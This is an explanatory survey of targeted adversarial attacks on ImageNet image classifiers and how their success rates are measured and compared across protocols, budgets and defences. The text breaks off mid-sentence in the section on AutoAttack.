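# Evaluating targeted adversarial attacks on large image classifiers

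## What a targeted attack on an image classifier is

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the classifier give it a wrong label. The change is usually so faint that a person would still name the image correctly. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one wrong class in advance, called the target class, and succeeds only if the classifier outputs that class. For example, if the target class for a photograph of a sled dog is "airliner", getting the classifier to label it as another breed of dog counts as a failure. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) argue in *On Success and Simplicity* that targeted attacks are worth studying for a practical reason, since they can cause one specific and highly dangerous prediction, while an untargeted attack causes an arbitrary mistake.

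### From pixels to a label

Most of this research uses ImageNet, which here means the images and labels from a yearly recognition contest that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers picked the 1,000 classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. No class may be an ancestor of another, so "dog" and "malamute" cannot both be on the list. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120, and the list has stayed the same since. The dataset has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images (50 per class).

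A classifier trained on this set takes in an image as an array of numbers. At a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, that makes 150,528 values between 0 and 255. The network turns them into 1,000 raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{1000}$, one for each class. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{z_j}}$$

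The label is the class with the highest probability. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so this is also the class with the highest logit.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a malamute a logit of 12 for "malamute", 10 for "Siberian husky", −1 for "airliner" and 0 for each of the other 997 classes. The probabilities are about 88% for malamute, 12% for husky and 0.0002% for airliner. An attacker has to close a logit gap of 2 to change the label to "husky" and a gap of 13 to change it to "airliner".

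### The perturbation and its budget

The perturbation is the difference $\delta = x' - x$ between the attacked image $x'$ and the source image $x$. It needs a limit because otherwise the attacker could paste in a picture of the target class. The usual perturbation budget caps the change to each pixel value, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. On ImageNet, $\epsilon$ is usually 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 6% of the range.

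With a cap of 16, an attack may change a pixel's red value of 200 to anything from 184 to 216. A red value of 250 may drop to 234 but can rise only to 255, where the scale ends. The cap applies to each value separately, so an attacker may change all 150,528 values by up to 16 at once. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept the cap at 16 or below in most of their experiments because people see changes that small as slight noise, if they notice them at all, and attacks within that limit still caused many errors.

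Some early work measured the size of a perturbation differently. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reported the root mean square of the change over all pixel values, which was around 23 for its attacks on single models. The later convention caps the change to each pixel value at 16, so the root mean square cannot exceed 16 either. These perturbations were therefore larger than the later convention allows.

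### Two goals

With $y$ for the correct class, $t$ for the target class and $f_i(x')$ for the probability that the classifier gives class $i$, the two goals are

$$\text{untargeted:}\quad \arg\max_i f_i(x') \ne y \qquad\qquad \text{targeted:}\quad \arg\max_i f_i(x') = t, \quad t \ne y$$

both subject to $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. Any attack that meets the targeted goal also meets the untargeted one, and the reverse rarely holds. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, point out that with only two classes the goals coincide. With 1,000 classes, 999 outputs satisfy the untargeted goal and a single one satisfies the targeted goal.

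The count understates the difference, because some of the 999 wrong classes are closer to the true class than others. An untargeted attack can produce whichever wrong class is closest, and a label set with 120 dog breeds often contains a close one. Kurakin and colleagues were not interested in errors that confuse one breed of sled dog with another, so they aimed their iterative attack at the class that the classifier rated least likely for the image, which tends to be very unlike the true class.

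Liu and colleagues took one image, of an anemone fish, and moved away from it in a plane spanned by two directions: the gradient of one network (VGG-16) and a random direction at right angles to it. Across the plane, each of five ImageNet networks produced between 9 and 21 different labels. So for each network, no point in the plane would work as a targeted attack for at least 97.9% of the classes. This is one image and one plane, but it fits with their finding that attacks taking a single step along the gradient mostly failed to produce the target class, however large the step. An attacker who wants a particular class has to search in many more directions.

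### The iterative gradient-sign attack

The standard search takes many small steps and recomputes the direction after each. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2016, and most later per-image attacks are variations on it. The targeted version works as follows.

1. Start from the source image, $x_0 = x$.
2. Feed the current image $x_n$ to the classifier and compute the loss for the target class, normally the cross-entropy $J(x_n, t) = -\log p_t$. The loss is large while the target class looks improbable and approaches zero as its probability approaches one.
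3. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels. The network's weights stay fixed. For each pixel value the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose.
4. Discard the size of each gradient entry and keep its sign. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Clip the result: any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the source image, or outside 0 to 255, goes back to the nearest permitted value.
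6. Repeat from step 2.

In one line,

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\, x_n - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_n, t)) \,\}$$

The untargeted version replaces $t$ with the correct class $y$ and the minus sign with a plus sign, so it moves the image away from $y$ without aiming for any particular wrong class.

Keeping only the sign of each gradient entry suits a per-pixel cap. If the loss were exactly linear, the best move under such a cap would be to change every value by the full amount allowed, in whichever direction lowers the loss. The loss would then fall by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Each entry is tiny, but there are about 150,000 of them, so the sum can be large. The attack takes small steps because the loss is not actually linear.

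With $\alpha = 2$ and $\epsilon = 16$, a red value of 200 that the gradient keeps pushing upwards reaches 216 after eight steps and stays there. Later steps still matter because the gradient's signs change as the image changes, so values can move back from the limit. Kurakin and colleagues' rule of thumb gave 20 steps of size 1 for $\epsilon = 16$. Zhao and colleagues later found that targeted attacks keep improving well beyond 20 steps. The benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) allows 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

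The attack has several names, including the basic iterative method and I-FGSM (iterative fast gradient sign method). *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites Madry and colleagues' observation that it is equivalent to projected gradient descent (PGD) when the change to each pixel is capped. Results reported for PGD and I-FGSM therefore come from much the same procedure.

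### What the attacker knows

Step 3 uses gradients, and computing them requires the network's weights. Wang and colleagues sort attacks by this kind of access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights of the victim model, the classifier on which success is measured, and computes gradients on it directly. In a query-based attack, the attacker can only submit images to the victim and observe the output. Score-based versions use the returned scores, while decision-based versions use only the label. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the image on a surrogate model, a different classifier whose weights they have, and hopes that it also works on the victim, which they never query. Many papers call the surrogate the "source model" and the victim the "target model", which is easy to confuse with the target class.

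Targeted attacks are much harder when the image can't be prepared on the network being attacked. Liu and colleagues prepared targeted attacks on each of five networks, using 100 images that all five classified correctly. The attacks produced the target class every time on the network used to prepare them, but only 0% to 4% of the time on the other four. Their untargeted attacks, with perturbations of about the same size, fooled the other networks 61% to 95% of the time. So the perturbations often still caused errors on other networks, but rarely produced the chosen label. Preparing the image on four networks at once and testing it on the fifth raised the targeted rate to between 11% and 46%, though with even larger perturbations of around 30.

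Transfer has improved since those 2016 results, but a gap to the white-box case remains. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a cap of 16, the Everywhere attack reached the target class on 99.8% of images in the white-box setting, 64.2% when the victim was VGG-16, and 23.0% when it was a vision transformer (ViT), whose design is quite different. White-box success rates are very poor predictors of transfer. Another attack in the same benchmark scored 100% on its own surrogate and 0.9% on the transformer.

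*Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why the target label is often lost when an attack is transferred from a surrogate network to a victim. Different networks tend to recognise the true class from overlapping parts of an image, so damaging those parts impairs all of them. The regions that matter for the target class differ much more between networks. Zeng and colleagues mapped these regions for 200 images attacked through VGG-16. On average, the surrogate's region covered 38% of the victim's when the victim was ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121, and 25% when it was Inception-v3. Spreading the target class over many blocks of the image raised the coverage to between 50% and 65%, but the average targeted success rate from that surrogate rose only from 0.2% to 10.2%. The mismatch is probably a cause of failure, but it can hardly be the only one, because most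 attacks still failed after the overlap improved.

More generally, *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), a paper on speech recognition, conjectures that an attack transfers less well the more precisely its goal is specified. CIFAR-10, a set of small images, has only 10 labels, while a speech recogniser has some $10^{26}$ possible five-word transcriptions. On this scale, ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be much closer to CIFAR-10, where transfer should be easier.

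### Adversarial training

Some victim models have undergone adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly generates attacked images against the current version of the network and trains it to label them correctly. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied this method to ImageNet by replacing 16 of the 32 images in every batch with attacked versions. Accuracy against one-step attacks with a cap of 16 rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by about one percentage point. Against the iterative attack towards the least likely class, accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 1.5%.

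That early weakness is a white-box result, so it is little evidence of how transfer attacks perform against later defended models. Wang and colleagues tried 14 attacks designed for targeted use on an adversarially trained victim model, and none made it predict the target class on more than 0.2% of images.

### Three ways to produce the perturbation

Three approaches compete for the best targeted attack:

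- A class-specific attacker is trained for a single target class and then serves any source image; in the best-known version it is a generator, a neural network that outputs a perturbation in one forward pass.
- A general attacker is one generator that takes the target class as an additional input and so serves many classes, or all of them.
- A per-image attack trains nothing and runs a loop like the one above afresh for every image.

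Advocates of per-image attacks and of trained attack models disagree about what makes a targeted perturbation transfer between networks. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) train one generator per target class. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, they argue that per-image attacks depend on the boundaries one particular network draws between classes, which vary from network to network, while a generator can learn what images of the target class have in common. In one of their comparisons, the generator did 16 times as well as the per-image attack. Zhao and colleagues reply that earlier studies typically stopped per-image attacks after 20 steps or fewer, long before they converged, and that with enough steps and a better loss these attacks compete with trained models. They also object that training an attack model requires images of the target class, which a real attacker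 may not have.

Training a separate generator for every ImageNet class takes 1,000 runs per surrogate. A general attacker avoids this, provided that one network can handle all 1,000 classes without getting worse at each of them. Zeng and colleagues, whose own method is per-image, doubt that it can, and they consider the training time and storage for all of ImageNet prohibitive even with a single network. Per-image attacks need no such training, but they require new computation for every image. Zhao and colleagues needed about one second per image for 100 steps on a single graphics processor. Which approach takes less computation therefore depends on how many images and target classes the attacker wants to cover.

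## How the targeted success rate is measured on ImageNet

The targeted success rate is the share of attacked images that the victim model assigns to the target class. Take $N$ source images, let $x'_k$ be the attacked version of image $k$ and $t_k$ its target class, and write $\hat{y}(x'_k)$ for the label that the victim gives. Then

$$\text{targeted success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\,[\,\hat{y}(x'_k) = t_k\,]$$

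where the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The untargeted rate has the same form, with $\hat{y}(x'_k) \ne y_k$ in the bracket and $y_k$ for the correct class. If a victim gives the target class to 412 of 1,000 attacked images, some other wrong class to 390 and the correct class to 198, the targeted rate is 41.2% and the untargeted rate is 80.2%.

It is worth checking whether a paper's success rate is targeted or untargeted. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues give only the untargeted formula and define the success rate as a misclassification rate, but they use the same name in their tables for targeted attacks. Most of the numbers in those tables can only be targeted rates, because they are close to zero on an adversarially trained victim model where even weak untargeted attacks score about 40%. The exception is OPS, an untargeted attack included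 for reference, which scores 45.2% on that model. The OPS entries for defended models are probably untargeted rates.

### Which victims go into the average

The formula above has a single victim. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, describe a contest at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference that averaged over many. Some teams submitted attacks and others submitted defended classifiers, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. With $D$ for the set of defences and $d(x'_k)$ for the label that defence $d$ gives, the score of a targeted attack was

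$$\frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d \in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\,[\,d(x'_k) = t_k\,]$$

An attack that crashed, or took more than 500 seconds on a batch of 100 images, got no points for the images it failed to process. The organisers dropped any defence that failed to label every image, so that attackers gained nothing by making a defence crash.

The winning targeted attack scored 40.2%, or 211,161 hits in 525,000 attempts (5,000 images against 105 defences). The best untargeted attack scored 78.2%. Success varied widely between defences, and every targeted attack in the contest met at least one defence on which it never succeeded. The average score also depends on which defences the other teams submitted. The winners had seen no transfer in their targeted attacks, so they prepared their images directly on several commonly used networks. Their score probably reflects how many defenders had built on those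 same networks, and it should not be read as a transfer rate.

Later papers mostly report each victim separately, but the name of a network does not fully identify it. Wang and colleagues point out that torchvision, a standard library of pretrained networks, has newer ResNet weights that were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust. Two papers that report results on "ResNet-50" may therefore have attacked different classifiers. Wang and colleagues recommend the newer weights, which are selected by setting `weights="DEFAULT"`. That setting loads whichever weights the library's maintainers currently prefer, so it would be even safer to state the exact version.

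### Which images count

If a victim model labels 76% of unaltered images correctly and every image counts, an untargeted attack that changes nothing scores 24%. A targeted attack that changes nothing succeeds only when the victim's mistake happens to be the target class, which would be about 0.02% of images if mistakes were spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes. Whether to count images that the victim already misclassifies therefore matters a lot for untargeted rates but little for targeted rates, as long as nobody picks the target by looking at the victim's prediction.

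Papers differ in how they handle images that a model misclassifies before the attack. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) takes one validation image from each of the 1,000 classes and scores each model only on the images it classified correctly before the attack, so the set of images can differ between models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) counts an image only if all the systems under comparison classify it correctly. This makes the systems comparable, but the weakest classifier excludes the most images, and those that remain are likely to be easier to recognise than the average photograph.

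Success in an untargeted attack is also ambiguous about what the victim's new label must differ from. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives three definitions. The new label may have to differ from the victim's own label for the source image, from the correct class of the source image, or from the correct class of the attacked image. The paper considers the three nearly equivalent when the classifier is accurate and the change is small. The targeted formula avoids the issue because it compares the new label only with $t_k$.

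Images that already show the target class can count as hits even though the attack has achieved nothing. In the full validation set, they add at most 0.1 percentage points to the success rate. In a test confined to ten classes with 50 images each, however, they make up a tenth of the images, so an attack that failed on all the others could still score 10%. Naseer and colleagues exclude these images, so their protocols have 450 source images per target in the ten-class test and 49,950 in the full validation set.

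### When the victim returns a list

A targeted attack on ImageNet normally counts as successful if the victim model ranks the target class first (top-1). This definition does not always fit commercial systems. Zhao and colleagues tested transfer attacks on the Google Cloud Vision API, which returns up to ten labels for an image, each with a confidence score of at least 50%. The scores are not probabilities and need not sum to one, so several labels can have high confidence. The service's labels also do not match the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

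They therefore counted a targeted attack as successful if the target class appeared anywhere in the returned list, and an untargeted attack as successful if the correct class was missing from it. They treated labels with similar meanings as the same class. They tested 100 images that the service had originally labelled correctly, and prepared the attacks on four surrogate models of different design, with 300 iterations. The best of the three attacks had a success rate of 18% when targeted and 51% when untargeted. The other two had targeted success rates of 7% and 8%.

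These figures are hard to compare with ordinary top-1 rates. The list rule makes the targeted goal easier, since the target may come tenth, and the untargeted goal harder, since the correct class must be absent from the list. Except where the service returns no labels, a top-1 rule could only have lowered the 18% targeted rate and raised the 51% untargeted rate. Under the list rule, an attack can also be both a targeted success and an untargeted failure, which is impossible under top-1. This happens when the list contains both the target class and the correct one.

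### Budget, iterations and saved files

A larger perturbation budget raises success rates and can change which attack scores higher. Zhao and colleagues compared their own per-image attack, which maximises the logit of the target class, with the class-specific generators of Naseer and colleagues. Both used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim. The generators had the higher success rate with a budget of 16 (79.6% against 75.9%), but the per-image attack was ahead with a budget of 8 (44.5% against 37.5%). *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports targeted rates of nearly 0% for most attacks with a budget of 4, and recommends 16 for targeted tests.

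The NIPS contest organisers drew a perturbation cap of 4, 8, 12 or 16 at random for each batch of 100 images, passed it to the attack, and clipped any output that exceeded it. A contest score is therefore an average over four caps and is not comparable with later results at a fixed cap of 16, even when those results use the contest's images.

The success rate of a per-image attack also depends heavily on the number of iterations, because targeted attacks converge slowly. The logit attack, transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, succeeded 29.3% of the time after 20 iterations and 72.5% after 300. Comparisons do not always hold this number constant. In *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) followed the settings of the original papers, running one per-image baseline for 10 iterations, another for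 20 and the logit attack for 300. The differences between those baselines therefore come partly from their iteration counts.

The measured success rate can also depend on whether the victim model receives the image before or after it is saved to a file. Attack programs compute with fractional pixel values, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Saving the image rounds the values, which can undo the attack. *DMS* (2024) lists the usual ways of rounding (rounding up, cutting off the fraction, or taking the nearest whole number) and proposes using the gradient of the attack's loss to choose the direction for each pixel, so that rounding weakens the attack as little as possible.

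The effect of rounding pixel values to whole numbers depends on the size of the perturbation. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) compares attacks with and without this constraint. The success rate hardly changes when the perturbation is large, but it can drop when the perturbation is small, because attacks that look for the smallest possible change leave the image just across the border between two classes, and rounding sometimes moves it back across. Carlini and Wagner used attacks of this kind in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), and they rounded every image before scoring it. When rounding spoiled an attack, they repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time.

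With a cap of 16, rounding to the nearest whole number moves a value by at most 0.5, so it should rarely change whether an attack succeeds. It has no effect if the attack starts from whole pixel values and moves them by 2 at a time, the step size Zhao and colleagues use. Wang and colleagues use steps of 1.6 on resized images, which does produce fractions. They note that several studies score attacks on unrounded values, and recommend saving the images in a standard format such as PNG or JPG before testing transfer. PNG stores the rounded values exactly, but JPG compression alters them further and can push a pixel past the cap. Scoring JPG images therefore also tests whether the attack survives compression, which Naseer and colleagues found to be the least effective of the four defences they tried against targeted attacks.

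### Who chooses the target class

Many of the wrong classes are much harder to reach than others, so the choice of target can decide the result. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three cases:

- **Average case:** pick the target at random among the wrong classes.
- **Best case:** attack towards every wrong class and report the one that was easiest to reach.
- **Worst case:** attack towards every wrong class and report the one that was hardest to reach.

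"Best" and "worst" are from the attacker's point of view. The best case is close to an untargeted attack, and misclassified images become a problem again. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, the best-case attack doesn't need to change the other 20% of images. Carlini and Wagner therefore used 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3, the model they attacked, had classified correctly.

Trying all 999 wrong classes for each image took too much computation, so one study sampled 100 of them at random and used the hardest class in the sample as the worst case. The sample has only about a one in ten chance of containing the hardest class overall, so the study's worst case is somewhat easier than the true one. Other researchers define the worst case as the class that the classifier ranks last for the source image, which takes less computation to find. That class is usually hard to reach, but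 not guaranteed to be the hardest.

Their white-box results, all on the same images and model, show how much the success rate can depend on the choice of target. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, succeeded on 100% of images when any wrong class would do, 2% with average-case targets and 0% with the hardest. Their own attacks succeeded every time in all three cases, but harder targets required larger perturbations. The average Euclidean length of the perturbation, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, was 0.32 in the easiest case, 0.96 in the average case and 2.22 in the hardest.

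Transfer tests have mostly used the average case. Zhao and colleagues object that this leaves out the harder targets that a real attacker may want. In their tests, attacks succeeded less often when the classifier ranked the target class lower.

### When the success rate stops being informative

When every attack succeeds on every image, the success rate can't distinguish between the attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) reports 100% success for white-box attacks on 11 networks, three of them trained on ImageNet, so it measures each network's robustness by the average perturbation size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead fix the success rate and look for the smallest perturbation that achieves it. They add that in the targeted setting, an average over all pairs of source and target class can differ from the figure for the hardest pair, so a paper has to say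 which one it reports.

Query-based attacks also need other measures because many of them eventually succeed if they can query the victim often enough. For score-based attacks, researchers usually fix the perturbation budget and report how many queries a success takes and the share of images on which the attack succeeds within a set number of queries. Square Attack is a score-based attack that *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes as query-efficient and independent of the model's gradient.

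HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack, estimates the direction of the gradient from the labels it receives and uses binary search to approach the boundary between classes. A targeted attack starts from an image with the target label and moves it step by step towards the source image. Because the image has the target label from the start, evaluations usually measure the distortion that remains after a given number of queries.

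### The main protocols

Most research on targeted transfer uses one of five test designs, two of which use images from the NIPS contest. The contest's organisers collected photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They released 1,000 images for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final scoring. The 1,000 development images, each with a correct class and an assigned target class, have become the standard small test set. Zhao and colleagues use them at 299 by 299 pixels, and Wang and colleagues resize them to 224 by 224.

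*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people judge attacked images, rejects the set on three grounds: some images have watermarks or look altered before any attack, attackers may be credited with successes on images that the victim already misclassifies, and the uniform image size is unrealistic. The second problem matters little for targeted rates, as shown above, and altered-looking images matter mainly when people are the judges. A more relevant weakness for targeted attacks seems to be that methods can now be tuned to the development images, which have been in public use for years. The organisers had wanted unseen images to prevent entrants from doing this.

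Each image in this set is assigned one target, so a test consists of 1,000 attacks. The score averages over both source images and target classes, which makes it an average-case rate in Carlini and Wagner's sense. It gives almost no information about any particular target, because each one comes up only about once.

Training class-specific generators for that many targets takes too much computation, so their designers fix a few targets and attack many images towards each. Yang and colleagues used eight target classes from earlier work and attacked all 1,000 contest images towards each. Naseer and colleagues used three designs based on the ImageNet validation set. The first, taken from Inkawhich and colleagues, uses ten classes as both sources and targets. The second keeps the ten targets but, for each target, draws source images from the other 999 classes. For the third, they divided the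 1,000 classes into 100 groups of ten and drew one target at random from each group.

| Protocol | Target classes | Source images per target | Attacks per victim | Share of all source–target class pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest images, assigned targets | up to 1,000 | about 1 | 1,000 | at most 0.1% |
| Contest images, 8 targets | 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 | at most 0.8% |
| 10 targets, sources from the same 10 classes | 10 | 450 | 4,500 | 0.009% |
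| 10 targets, sources from all classes | 10 | 49,950 | 499,500 | 1% |
| 100 targets, sources from all classes | 100 | 49,950 | 4,995,000 | 10% |

The last column gives the share of the 999,000 possible pairs of a source class and a different target class that the attacks cover. Even five million attacks cover only a tenth of the pairs.

Changing the source images seems to make little difference to the success rate. Naseer and colleagues trained generators on ResNet-50 and used them to attack VGG-19. With the same ten targets, they scored 79.0% on the 450-image design and 78.2% on the 49,950-image design. With DenseNet-121 as the victim, they scored 81.6% on the second design. Zhao and colleagues tested the same method with those ten targets on the 1,000 contest images and got 79.6%.

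Changing the targets makes more difference. When Naseer and colleagues went from 10 targets to 100, the success rate fell from 78.2% to 69.6% on VGG-19 and from 81.6% to 77.5% on DenseNet-121. The rates for two older generator methods in the same comparison fell by 10 to 14 points. The ten targets must have been easier, on average, than the hundred, because each target had its own generator throughout, so the drop cannot come from one network having to handle more classes.

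The results of Yang and colleagues are harder to interpret because the targets and the number of classes per generator changed together. Their general attacker averaged 51.1% over six victims with eight targets, using a single generator for all eight classes. It averaged 29.1% over the same victims with the contest's assigned targets, using 20 generators, each trained for 50 classes. The logit attack, which involves no training and ran under both protocols, offers a partial check. Its average also fell, from 3.2% to 2.0%. Some of the generators' drop probably comes from harder targets, though rates this close to zero are a poor basis for estimating how much.

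### How precise a success rate is

Suppose an attack with a single fixed target succeeds on 500 of 1,000 images. If the images are a random sample, the standard error of the rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 percentage points. A 95% interval is about twice that on either side, so the result is 50% plus or minus 3 points, before any variation between targets is counted. Two attacks that score 50% and 52% on such a test may well be equally good, although a comparison image by image on the same 1,000 images can detect smaller differences than the two separate intervals suggest. On the 100 images of the Google Cloud Vision test, the interval around the best attack's 18% is about plus or minus 8 points.

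Attacking more images does not remove the uncertainty that comes from having few targets. By the same formula, a rate of 50% over 499,500 attacks has an interval of only 0.14 points on either side, but that interval describes performance on those ten targets alone. For estimating performance on ImageNet's classes in general, the sample size is in effect ten. If success varied between targets with a standard deviation of 15 points (a figure assumed here for illustration), the average over ten randomly chosen targets would be uncertain by about 9 points either way, and the average over a hundred by about 3. The contest set has only 1,000 attacks, but if each image has its own randomly drawn target, its interval of plus or minus 3 points already includes the variation between targets. It can therefore estimate the average over all classes more precisely than a test with ten targets and 500 times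 as many attacks.

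## Whether targeted success is a fair test of a defended classifier

Researchers who test a defence usually report its robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, but they disagree about which attacks to use. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) argue that accuracy under targeted attacks is much more meaningful on ImageNet, because an untargeted attack may only make the classifier confuse one dog breed with a similar one. They credit this view to a 2018 paper by Athalye and colleagues. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) reply that a defence must also withstand untargeted attacks, and that resisting only targeted attacks is an easier standard to meet.

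Athalye co-wrote both the original recommendation and the reply, and the two are compatible. Making a classifier output a chosen class is harder than causing any misclassification, so targeted success is a demanding test for an attack but a lenient one for a defence. Engstrom and colleagues say the recommendation applied to evaluating attacks, not to showing that a defence is secure.

### Which wrong classes untargeted attacks produce

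The dog-breed argument depends on how often a successful untargeted attack only moves an image to a class similar to the correct one. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, measured this for transfer attacks between five convolutional networks, from AlexNet to DenseNet-121, and two vision transformers. They kept only the 19,025 validation images that all seven networks classified correctly, and attacked them with PGD and with Carlini and Wagner's attack. Each attack steered the surrogate towards a selected class. They counted a transfer as untargeted when the victim predicted neither that class nor the correct one.

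The study covers 289,244 attacked images that transferred to the victim model. For 71.1% of them, the model's new label was already among its five most likely classes for the source image, and for 59.6% it was among the top three. The paper also gives a top-five count of 215,717, which would be 74.6%. The correct class takes one of the five places, so for most images the error fell on one of four classes out of the 999 wrong ones.

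Ozbulak and colleagues then used the WordNet hierarchy to group the classes, and counted how often the wrong label came from the same group as the correct one. The last column below gives the share expected if wrong labels were spread evenly over the other 999 classes.

| Group | Classes in group | Wrong label in same group | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
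| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Wheeled vehicle | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% |
| Feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Clothing | 49 | 38.8% | 4.8% |
| Aircraft | 4 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Mechanism | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Dogs are the extreme case, with swaps within the canine group making up 15.6% of all the transfers in the study. Discarding these swaps would still leave most of the untargeted successes. The two measures of a near miss also sometimes disagree, because a network can be likely to confuse classes that aren't close relatives in WordNet. Images from the "mechanism" group almost never received another mechanism's label, yet 63.8% of them received a label from the victim's top five.

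These results show that untargeted transfer rates on ImageNet consist largely of errors the victim was already close to making. But 29% of the errors fell outside the top five, so the results don't show that untargeted tests are worthless. Ozbulak and colleagues ask for evaluations that take the class hierarchy into account, and point out that confusing two brown dogs is not comparable to a self-driving car misreading a road sign. They capped perturbations at 38, more than twice the usual 16, to get many transfers. A smaller cap would probably raise the share of near misses.

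### The dispute over adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing is a variant of adversarial training that also penalises any difference between the logits of an image and those of its attacked version. For a batch of $m$ images, with $J$ for the usual adversarial training loss and $z(x)$ for the vector of logits, the network minimises

$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|z(x_i) - z(x'_i)\|_2^2$$

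where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Kannan and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network for about six days on some 50 graphics processors, using targeted attacks throughout.

They then tested it with eight kinds of white-box attack, each aimed either at a random class or at the class the network rated least likely. The cap was as high as 16, and attacks ran for up to 10 steps. Under the most damaging attack, the network still labelled 27.9% of validation images correctly, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without the penalty and 0.7% for ordinary training. The best earlier defence in their comparison scored 1.5%.

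Engstrom and colleagues examined the pretrained residual network released with the published code. They first used the original evaluation code and found that raising the number of steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. They then ran their own PGD attack for up to 1,000 steps, with random target classes and a perturbation cap of 16. The network assigned the target class to 98.6% of images, the correct class to 0.6%, and another class to the remaining 0.8%. Under an untargeted attack with the same cap, accuracy was 0.1%.

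They also plotted the loss around individual images. Near the source image, the defended network sometimes had a bumpier loss surface than an ordinary network, and gradient descent needed more steps to cross it. Both networks ended at roughly 0% accuracy at this cap, so the extra steps were the defence's only visible effect.

Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence but said the numbers in their paper came from different models, which they had not released, so the 27.9% went unchecked. But that figure came from attacks of at most 10 steps, and the result on the released model gives little reason to think it would have held under longer attacks.

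This episode is often useful as a warning about weak attacks, but it is poor evidence that targeted tests are too lenient. The released model failed the targeted test once the attack ran long enough, and switching to an untargeted attack lowered accuracy by only another half a percentage point. The case against relying on targeted tests is mainly logical: an attacker who only wants an error can choose whichever wrong class is easiest.

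The same logic applies to training. In standard adversarial training, the attacker looks for the perturbation that most increases the loss on the correct class. Engstrom and colleagues note that the attacker in logit pairing instead reduced the loss on some other class, so training need not include the most damaging perturbations.

### AutoAttack

*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) describes untargeted attacks with a perturbation cap of 4 as the most common setup for ImageNet models, and as harder to defend against than an earlier targeted setup, which had a larger cap. Scores from the two setups are not comparable because both the attack's goal and the cap differ.

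The standard test of this kind is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It is applied to each image that the classifier labels correctly. Two of the four attacks use target classes, although the final score is untargeted.

1. Run an untargeted version of PGD that increases the cross-entropy loss on the correct class and adjusts its own step size.
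2. Rank the wrong classes by their logits on the unaltered image and take the top nine. Run PGD towards each of them in turn, with a different loss.
3. Run FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, towards each of the same nine classes.
4. Run the score-based Square Attack for up to 5,000 queries.
5. Count the image as robust only if every attack has failed to change the label to any wrong class.

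The loss in step 2 compares the logit of the correct class $y$ with that of the target class $t$:

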